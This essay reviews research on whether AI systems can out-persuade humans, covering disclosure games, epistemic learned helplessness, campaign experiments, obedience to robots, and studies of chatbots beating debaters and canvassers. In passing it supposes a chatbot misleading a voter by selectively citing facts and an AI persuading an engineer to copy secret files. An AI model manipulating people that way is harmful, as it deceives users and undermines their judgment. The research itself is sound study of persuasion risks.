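Economists call this process unraveling. By the end, buyers know what every car is worth, including the worst ones, whose owners have said nothing. Buyers don't need to understand engines or be cleverer than the sellers, and charm doesn't help a seller who withholds his report. This result is encouraging for anyone worried about a persuader far more intelligent than its listeners.

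It depends on strong conditions: the seller can't misreport, showing the report costs him nothing, and the buyer knows he has one. Suppose half of the sellers never had a report and buyers can't tell which half. Among 100 sellers, 50 are silent because they have no report, and their cars are worth $6,000 on average. Another 20 have reports but hide them because their cars are worth only $2,000 or $4,000. The average value of those 70 cars is about $5,140, so a sensible buyer pays a silent seller that much, and the owner of a $2,000 car gets over $3,000 more than it is worth. A buyer who kept assuming the worst would offer all 70 sellers $2,000, and those with decent cars and no report would refuse to sell.

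Joan is closer to the second case. She can check a vote in the legislature, but she doesn't know which other facts the chatbot could have mentioned. If she suspected its intent, she could ask for the three worst votes by the candidate it was promoting and count a vague answer against him. But a system willing to mislead her might list three mild ones instead.

### Ignoring arguments that are too good

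A more drastic defense is to stop responding to certain kinds of argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most people are right to do this most of the time.

When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a book of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other pseudohistorians. They all seemed to have overwhelming evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood couldn't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, and he has accepted the views of archaeology professors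 ever since.

Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If a false argument would sound as convincing as a true one, then sounding convincing is no evidence for an argument's conclusion. Suppose Joan thinks a surprising claim has a 10% chance of being true. An ordinary speaker can make a convincing case for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If he makes a convincing case for this claim, she should raise her estimate to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. A brilliant speaker can make a convincing case for 95% of claims, whether true or false. If he makes a convincing case for this claim, her estimate should stay at 10%, since 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.855) = 0.10.

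This may be the best argument for resistance, because it implies that a persuader can become so skilled that it persuades less. As a system gets better at arguing for any position, listeners who know this should give its arguments less weight.

This is hard to know. Velikovsky's book convinced Alexander so thoroughly that he could barely bring himself to look for rebuttals, and he came to distrust his own judgment only after several rounds of them and a collection of rival crackpots. Someone who talks to one chatbot may never see it argue the other side. The policy also only discounts how convincing an argument sounds, so it gives Joan no reason to ignore the three facts she has checked. And Alexander ended up deferring to professors rather than thinking for himself, which works only as long as nobody has persuaded the professors.

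The policy also has a serious drawback, because it rejects true conclusions along with false ones. Joan's estimate stays at 10% even if the claim is true and the brilliant speaker is honest. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird, so people there who refuse to believe weird things will keep believing in astrology. He is glad that some people never learn this helplessness, since only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. People who treated a truthful and very capable AI this way would learn from it only what they could check by other means.

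### Election campaigns before AI

Before chatbots, some of the best evidence on mass persuasion came from elections, where professionals spend heavily trying to change people's minds. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) analyzed 49 field experiments in the United States, in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters and left similar ones alone.

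Forty of the experiments were earlier work by other researchers, and their average effect on which candidate people supported in general elections was zero. The other nine were new, and most tested door-to-door canvassing by the organization Working America in 2015 and 2016. These nine increased the statistical evidence on personal contact more than tenfold, and their average effect was also zero. Opposing campaigns couldn't have hidden a real effect by countering the canvassing, because they didn't know which voters had been assigned to receive it.

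There were exceptions. When campaigns contacted voters many months before the election, the voters often changed their preference, but the change faded before election day, and the same methods usually had no effect when the election was near. Campaigns also had some success when the opposing candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they worked hard to find the voters who cared. In one state, Working America used early experiments to choose its targets, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that this won it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and intuition would have.

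Campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures too, where voters can't go by party. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the end of a general election, voters have already heard whatever they care to remember, and most of it points them toward the party they already support.

An average of zero could hide large effects in opposite directions. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck looked for this pattern in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context* (2020). They tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. An advertisement moved opinions of the candidate it was about by around 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over one point on a 0 to 100 scale. Effects were similarly small for Republicans, Democrats and independents, for attacks and positive messages, and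 in battleground states and elsewhere.

These results are good evidence that money and professional skill don't give campaigns easy control over how people vote. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement can't answer an objection and a canvasser has only a few minutes and a script. In Mercier's theory, argument is one of the two ways past a plausibility check, and most mass persuasion leaves no room for it. He told 80,000 Hours that a philosopher like Peter Singer would probably be far more persuasive if he could talk with each of his readers. Mercier didn't see how anyone could do that on a large scale, because people don't have the time, and Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. But a chatbot can already respond to the objections of anyone who does start a conversation, which Singer's books can't do.

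### Acting against one's own interest

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most specific prediction on this side in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest." They argue that some error in such tasks is unavoidable, and they believe trained humans are already close to the minimum.

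The prediction is narrower than it may seem. It doesn't apply to opinions people can change without giving anything up, and Joan gives up nothing obvious by voting for the other candidate. It also compares AI with trained humans, some of whom are alarmingly good at persuasion. Con artists, for example, talk people out of their savings. An AI exactly as good as a skilled con artist would be consistent with the prediction, and it could work on a million people at once.

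Most existing experiments don't test whether an AI could talk someone into a dangerous act. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a study in which AI systems tried to persuade people either to believe a claim, which required no sacrifice, or to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. They note that people often give to charity anyway, so success at this is little evidence that an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous. The same objection applies to a more recent finding, mentioned by Simon, that AI can beat experienced campaigners at getting people to part with their money.

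A better test would give participants something they badly wanted to keep and no good reason to hand it over. Some would talk to an AI and others to experienced salespeople or negotiators, with equal time and the same tools, and the researchers would count how many in each group gave it up. A month later, they would ask the people who gave it up whether they still thought they had chosen well, because anyone who did may not have acted against their own interest. Ethical limits would keep the stakes low, so even this test would not closely match an attempt to persuade an engineer to copy secret files.

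Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their prediction needs sharpening. For example, they aren't sure how much allowance to make for people's limited patience. If an AI persuaded someone by arguing for nine hours, longer than any human persuader would, it isn't clear whether that would count against their prediction.

### What this position predicts

If human resistance holds, experiments and experience should show most of the following:

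- People respond much more to sound arguments and true facts than to weak or false ones, so a better persuader gains little when its case is bad.
- Good reason to suspect the speaker's motives reduces the effect considerably. Learning only that the speaker is a machine matters less, unless people think machines are incompetent.
- Effects are smallest where people have firm loyalties and have already heard both sides, and they tend to fade before people act on them.
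- Tired or distracted people change their minds less than alert ones.
- As people find out that AI can argue for anything, each argument moves them less, even if the arguments are improving.
- AI does no better than trained people at getting someone to act against her own interest.

A large persuasive effect wouldn't by itself count against the position, because people ought to change their minds when a chatbot tells them true and relevant things they didn't know. The position would be hard to defend if false claims persuaded people just as much, or if learning who was paying for the conversation made no difference.

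## How far people accept AI authority in the first place

Both sides assume that people are skeptical of AI authority, and disagree about how much this protects them. But someone may sincerely say she would never take orders from a machine and then do what one tells her. If so, it would take far less than superhuman persuasion to overcome her skepticism.

### Orders from a machine

Most experiments on orders from machines borrow from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), he ordered 40 people to punish someone with increasingly severe electric shocks, in what they believed was a study of learning. The shock generator had 30 switches, labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock." The victim was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. Twenty-six of the 40 people obeyed to the end.

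Milgram's well-known 65% obedience rate depended heavily on the circumstances. According to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, obedience across his variations ranged from 0% to 92.5% and averaged about 43%. It changed with the setting, the distance to the victim and whether the experimenter was present. An obedience rate for a robot authority therefore means little without the rate for a human authority in the same situation.

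In Poland, *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared 20 people who took orders from a professor with 20 who took them from a humanoid robot. Ethical limits now allow only ten switches in such experiments. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten, and Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that nobody refused before the seventh. With groups this small, the true rates of full obedience could still differ by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

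People have obeyed machines less when the task was boring than when it was cruel. Researchers at the University of Manitoba had participants rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. If someone wanted to stop, the experimenter answered with increasingly insistent prompts, beginning with "Please continue. We need more data." For half the participants the experimenter was an actor in a lab coat, and for the rest a 58-centimeter-tall robot with a child's voice. With the robot, 46% of people kept going until time ran out, compared with 86% with the actor. The researchers had expected people to more or less ignore the robot, they recalled in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014).

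In *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), the group then tried other machines and found no sign that a robot's body affected obedience. 38% of people finished the task with a disc-shaped robot, and 50% finished it with a machine resembling a computer server.

Konrad Maj and his colleagues later repeated the file-renaming task in Poland, and SWPS University reports a smaller gap, with 63% obeying a humanoid robot and 75% a human. However, people worked less hard for the robot. They took an average of 82 seconds per file and renamed 224 files, compared with 23 seconds and 355 files under a human.

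In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021), participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles. When a participant asked to stop practicing, a human or robot coach urged her to continue. People complied with robots for up to 11 minutes and with a human for longer. A second group, drawn from an organization with a strict chain of command, showed the same pattern.

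| Experiment | Measure of obedience | Human in charge | Machine in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressed all ten shock switches | 90% | 90% |
| Geiskkovitch and colleagues | Renamed files until time ran out | 86% | 38% to 50% |
| SWPS University | Obeyed while renaming files | 75% | 63% |
| Haring and colleagues, first study | Average time spent complying | 21.5 minutes | Under 10 minutes |

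People usually obeyed machines less than they obeyed humans, but they still obeyed them a good deal. "We need more data" is hardly an argument, so the people who kept renaming files probably did it because the experimenter told them to, not because the reasoning convinced them.

Researchers had put the robot in charge, so people who obeyed it may have been accepting the researchers' authority rather than the robot's. A chatbot that told a stranger at home to rename 5,000 files would not have that backing and would presumably be ignored. But many machines that give real orders will have the backing of an employer, a hospital or an army, and the experiments are a fair model for those.

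Part of the gap may exist because people care less what a machine thinks of them. In *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) attribute employees' weaker compliance to lower fear of being judged. Compliance rose when the AI supervisor seemed more human. In four experiments with 1,701 people, employees were also consistently less willing to carry out unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This resistance doesn't depend on whether the instruction is good or bad, and a more humanlike system might overcome it without making any argument.

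### Advice that people are free to ignore

Chatbots mostly give advice rather than orders, and people who would resent an order may welcome a suggestion. Research on machine advice predates chatbots and has found both reluctance and willingness to follow it. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to abandon a statistical forecaster after seeing it make mistakes, even when it had outperformed a human. In 2019, Jennifer Logg and her colleagues described "algorithm appreciation." Their participants revised their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes.

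Unlike those two groups, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, studied an AI that could hold a conversation about someone's marriage. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, they recruited 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group discussed hobbies with it. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution.

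Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice. More than 60% did so even when the advice was highly consequential, time-consuming or hard to reverse. Among people who considered their problem very severe, 62% did. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate only slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These numbers are high for people who had just heard a warning. But they are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. In the hobby group, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's suggestions, so a large share of people apparently say yes to this question whatever the topic. The researchers saw no evidence of algorithm aversion, but they had no human adviser for comparison, so people might have followed a human even more often.

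The study also can't separate deference from agreement. If a chatbot tells a man to see a doctor about his knee, he may go because the chatbot said so, because its explanation made sense, or because he was going anyway. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they weren't all carrying out existing plans.

By Raz's test, the chatbot hadn't earned much authority. People who followed its personal advice reported feeling better, but so did people who followed its advice about hobbies. At the follow-up, the personal conversations had improved well-being no more than the ones about hobbies.

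### The recommendation or the reasons

If people actually refused to defer to an AI, that could protect those who would otherwise follow it just because it said so, but not those convinced by its reasons.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to tell these apart in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They gave participants everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish choice) to 50 (the generous one).

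In the first experiment, 189 people read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants thought it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy." People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI, by 57.6 to 51.1 on a 100-point scale, but the advice had no detectably greater effect under his name. However, the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference of around ten points, nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

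In the second experiment, 490 people put questions to a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates were slacking to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated its advice at −33, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma. People who had used the useless version changed their answers about as much as those who had used the helpful one, and any difference was too small for the experiment to detect.

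Perhaps they had simply found the reasons good. The third experiment tested this with 663 people. AdviceAI recommended the selfish option to all of them, but it justified the recommendation in one of three ways:

- with the reasons used before, such as what the seller could do with another $100;
- with no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the dilemma;
- with absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and resent a low price.

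The bare recommendation moved people about 7 points toward the selfish choice. The one with good reasons wasn't detectably more effective, and the one with absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people were deferring, but only after a quick check that the advice "seems good enough." A separate team led by Sebastian Krügel also found that adding a justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice on a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive.

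This conclusion warrants caution. The reported averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, so reasons may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. People also know why someone might prefer $300 to $200, so a bare recommendation could have prompted them to supply that reason themselves. They would then have been partly agreeing rather than deferring. And no group reread the dilemma and answered again without a recommendation, so it is hard to say how much of the 7-point shift the recommendation caused.

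The deference was also mild. After hearing the selfish recommendation, with or without good reasons, people averaged 17 on the generous side of the scale, down from 25. They gave the AI's opinion some weight alongside their own, much as Joan did with the seventeen facts she never checked. It did not replace their own reasons, as epistemic authority does in Zagzebski's account.

The quick check fits the second position's view that listeners notice when something is off. Studies of medical advice give similar results. In *But it sounded confident*, people's trust ratings were about two points lower for inaccurate chatbot advice than for accurate advice. But a capable persuader would avoid anything as easy to catch as a talking laptop.

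### Titles and uniforms

People often judge expertise by a title or a white coat. In ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots*, an expert warns that AI systems can imitate these signals without having the expertise. If people were inclined to accept AI authority, giving a chatbot a credential should make it noticeably more convincing.

The evidence on how far people accept AI authority is limited. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) attributed health advice to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Of the variation that other factors didn't explain, the label accounted for about 3% in how credible people found the advice and about 1% in whether they thought someone should take it. Licensed clinicians had a small advantage. Participants were judging advice given to a fictional character, so they had nothing to lose by approving of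 it.

An AI's endorsement doesn't seem to influence people much either. In *Is AI Agreement Reassuring?*, 415 people looked at a doctor's online profile. A note that AI systems agreed with 90% of the doctor's diagnoses didn't significantly change their view of the doctor or their intention to visit, but neither did the same note about human experts. An AI that disagrees with a doctor may have more influence. Researchers at Penn State found that disagreement made patients less certain, especially those who already considered machines accurate and objective.

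An official manner can even make people more cautious. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a trial in which community health workers in India used chatbots with different personas. The Health-Dept-Bot persona slowed the workers down and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A friendly, storytelling persona had the opposite effect. On questions the workers could already answer, its tone came across as a colleague agreeing with them, and they went along without thinking. People who are wary of machines that give orders may therefore be less wary of one that sounds like a friend.

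Landrum and colleagues report that people who are skeptical of conventional medical authority may judge AI advice more favorably. In the field experiment *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients randomly given access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to follow their physicians' advice. Researchers also observed lower compliance, although attendance at appointments, purchases of medicine and completion of tests didn't materially change. Some patients may have shifted part of their doctors' authority to the chatbot, but they may also just have become harder to please.

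### What people say and what they do

People tell researchers they trust AI advisers less than human ones. Medical Xpress' *Study shows people place little trust in Dr. ChatGPT* (2024) reports that people found medical advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed an AI was involved, even if a doctor was involved too. They also said they were less willing to follow it. Medical Economics describes a University of Kent study in which people preferred human moral advisers to AI ones that gave identical advice.

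What people say about AI advice is a poor predictor of how they respond to it. The largest comparison, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more but still tended to adjust their moral judgments toward the AI's advice. In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants largely said that the AI hadn't affected their answers and that its recommendation was no reason to change them. Yet those given a bare recommendation had, on average, moved toward it.

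Skepticism of AI authority looks real but uneven. It is strongest against orders, where people have sometimes obeyed a machine only about half as much as a human in the same role. Skepticism of AI advice shows up mostly in what people say. They rate the AI lower than a person but give its opinion about as much weight, as far as these fairly small experiments can show.

This is awkward for both positions. The people who followed AdviceAI's bare recommendation were given no new reasons, so a firm refusal to defer should have protected them, but they seem to have held that attitude without applying it. Supporters of the first position think such a refusal would be useless against good arguments, but these people were influenced without any. Supporters of the second can point out that these people rejected nonsense, but even a system that isn't superhuman can avoid talking nonsense.

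Skepticism may have more effect before a conversation begins, but these experiments couldn't show that, because the researchers showed everyone the advice. Landes and colleagues suspect that AI moral advisers would have trouble attracting users, because people dislike the idea of taking moral advice from a machine. Someone who never asks a chatbot what to do about the laptop won't be influenced by its answer, even if she would have readily deferred to it.

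## How persuasive AI systems are compared with people

AdviceAI shifted people's answers with little attempt to persuade them. Researchers have also tested systems instructed to persuade, often against people who had money at stake. The systems were about as persuasive as people in early tests, and more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in the most recent ones.

### From parity to a lead

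*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies available by May 2025, with 17,422 participants in total. AI's average lead over human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, where 0.2 would usually count as small. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.09.

Results differed between studies far more than chance would explain, so this average doesn't describe any particular system well. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and in seven of the twelve, people read a single message and couldn't reply. Hölbling and colleagues analyzed several factors together and found that AI did better in conversations than in single messages. But their analysis also implied that the GPT-3 models were more persuasive than the GPT-4 ones, which is hard to believe. They acknowledge that twelve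 results are too few to separate the effects of that many factors.

In one of the seven studies, AI was already more persuasive than people. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz and paid other people to influence those answers. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader wanted 59.9% of the time with a human and 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's lead was about 10 percentage points for wrong answers and 3.5 for right ones, which most people chose anyway.

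Claude's lead over the human persuaders also started at about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question, while the humans' success held steady. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Seeing through a human persuader in the same way made almost no difference. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but the result fits Mercier's view that people lower their trust in a source that has misled them.

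The study was a fairly easy test for the AI. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers who typed about 14 words per question, while Claude wrote about 70. Even so, a second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders.

Voters should be harder to persuade than quiz takers, who mostly have no loyalties to overcome. In the three-country experiments that Simon describes, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate and told every participant that they were talking to an AI. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that two months before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about 10 points.

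The pro-Harris shift was about four times the effect of advertisements in earlier American elections, but the figure for advertisements comes from other studies with different participants.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Kalla had earlier co-written the analysis of 49 field experiments that found campaign contact had no average effect in general elections.

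A chatbot raised the share of people in favor of letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. The video on that issue failed to play, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 points. These figures count people who ended up on the persuader's side, so they aren't comparable to average shifts on a 100-point scale. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using older models, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

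A chatbot that writes more than 600 words and answers objections has an obvious advantage over a short video. Comparing the two can help a campaign decide what to buy, but it can't show whether AI persuades better than a person with the same opportunity to talk.

### Against debaters and canvassers

For their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 people, who held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals for a median of 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were instructed to persuade by providing information.

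The researchers recruited ordinary people and three groups of experts (tournament winners, debaters and canvassers) to compete against the AI. The ordinary people were workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. To find the first expert group, the researchers held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 Prolific workers and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves, and the researchers paid them to study the issues. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

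| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

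Skill and preparation helped people persuade, and the debaters' effect was almost twice that of the ordinary workers. The AI's effect was larger still, at about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different human groups.

A group average could hide a few unusually persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments. After they adjusted for luck, the largest human effect was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were noticeably above the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about sixteen.

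The AI's lead was slightly smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones based on facts.

### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

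The second experiment tested two ways to close the gap. The first was coaching, for which 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each conversation had moved the other person, and find out what the AI would have written at any point.

The coached debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims that someone could check, but the improvement in their persuasiveness, about 1 point, was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points. Its lead over the same debaters' group before coaching had been 6.0 points, counting only AI conversations from the first experiment. (The 4.6 in the table uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

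The other method, used in the second experiment, was to make some of the AI persuaders write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The constrained AI did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The unconstrained AI beat the constrained one by 4.2 points, although both kept people talking for about the same number of turns.

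The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write and how fast. The researchers think the important factor was the number of checkable claims, accurate or not. The unconstrained AI made about 37 per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Persuasion was also more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words.

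Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell about half as much.

But the number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. The coaching figures imply that the debaters made about three checkable claims per conversation before coaching and fewer than five afterwards. The constrained AI made about twelve and was only as persuasive as the debaters, so the debaters apparently persuaded people more per claim.

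The constraint also changed several things at once, because shorter messages contain fewer claims and slower ones give people more time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less opportunity to think of them. A cleaner test would keep speed and length fixed and vary only the number of claims.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that more information doesn't always persuade people more. They told half of their chatbots to rely on information and the rest simply to persuade. Overall, the information prompt brought no advantage. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Conversations with more named sources and numbers didn't change minds more either. Conversations that suggested concrete actions, such as calling a state representative, did change minds more, but people who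 were already changing their minds may have led the chatbot to make more of those suggestions.

These results are consistent with the constraint experiment, because even a chatbot with the plain prompt can write several hundred words of argument. Chen and colleagues varied the style of argument, while Hackenburg and colleagues varied how much the AI could say. Waldron reports that chatbots in the election experiments became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, but Chen and colleagues suggest that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general. Facts seem to matter, but telling a model to use more of them doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

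Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation for Claude's lead in their quiz. Claude used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely," and people were more likely to follow persuaders who used such words. That can't explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because the AI used fewer of these words than they did.

### An advantage that needs no authority

An AI doesn't need authority to give someone a lot of information. A person who hears 37 claims can be persuaded if they find enough of them believable and relevant. Refusing to defer to AI would be a defense if AI were more persuasive than humans because people trusted it for being an AI, but the evidence suggests otherwise.

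The AI's lead over the debaters doesn't prove this by itself. Nobody told the participants who their partner was, but a 294-word reply in under a second is a strong hint that it was a machine. Participants also rated the AI as more humanlike when it wrote briefly and slowly. Some may have guessed they were talking to a machine and given its claims more credit for that reason.

Other experiments make this explanation less likely. Voters in the three election experiments knew they were talking to an AI, and it still shifted their views. Waldron also describes a study in which a chatbot's arguments reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert.

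Still, large amounts of information might create a kind of authority during the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list three reasons why more claims might persuade more:

- Each claim may add a little to the case.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person.
- People may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Their data can't distinguish between these three cases. In the first two, people are responding to reasons, so refusing to defer wouldn't reduce the effect. In the third, the sheer quantity makes the speaker seem to know the subject, much as a white coat would, so someone who had learned to distrust impressive displays could resist part of the effect.

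People also have to take more on trust as the number of claims rises. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a person would have about 23 seconds per claim to read the chatbot's messages, write her own, and check what it said. A skeptic who refused to accept anything on the chatbot's word would have to withhold judgment on most of what it said until she could look things up.

### Giving away money

People give up nothing by changing an opinion on a 100-point scale, so the fourth experiment tested whether participants would give away money. Each could donate any part of a £1 study bonus to Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

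Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7% of the bonus. The AI persuaded somewhat more people to give, and those who gave donated more on average.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the difference in pence is well established. Linch argues that the claim is overstated because success with fractions of a pound may not extend to ordinary donations. A person deciding whether to give £20 a month from her own account has more reason to hesitate than someone given £1 in a study.

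The experiment also doesn't retest the theory about the number of claims. Earlier research had found that information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, and that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior could be unrelated, so the researchers told Claude to use a particular kind of fact, about what a single donation achieves. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, including ones it had no instructions to use. People who felt convinced may just have given it high marks for everything.

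The donations are relevant to the question of authority because they show that an AI can change what people do without giving an order, at least when it costs them little. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to charity experiments applies here too, so the donations are weak evidence that an AI could get people to act against their own interest.

### How far the results reach

All of these conversations took place in writing, where an AI's speed matters most. Typing speed doesn't matter when a canvasser talks to someone at the door, and she can also use her facial expressions, voice and presence. In the experiments, the researchers disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text and didn't let human persuaders type while they waited, so the persuaders had to write every reply from scratch. An organization that sends political text messages would let its staff paste in prepared answers.

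But talking in person may help humans less than one would expect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one study in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study compared a person with an AI face to face.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked with, so no experiment here compared an AI with someone the listener already trusted, such as a sister. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might also do better than debaters and canvassers.

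The study's participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to stay and read. They perhaps also had less reason to resist, since no family or community would notice if they changed their minds about a policy. Few of them would have closed the window after the first long message, but many people outside the study may do so. When the researchers contacted participants again months later, most of the effect on attitudes had disappeared.

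### Whether this is superhuman

Superhuman persuasion requires a clear lead over the best humans on several important dimensions, and there is now strong evidence of such a lead on one of them. In short written conversations about policy with strangers, AI was clearly more persuasive than any group of people researchers could assemble, and no individual reliably matched it. Hackenburg and colleagues consider it settled that AI is more persuasive than people in text, and think the open questions are how and where people will use this ability, and for whom.

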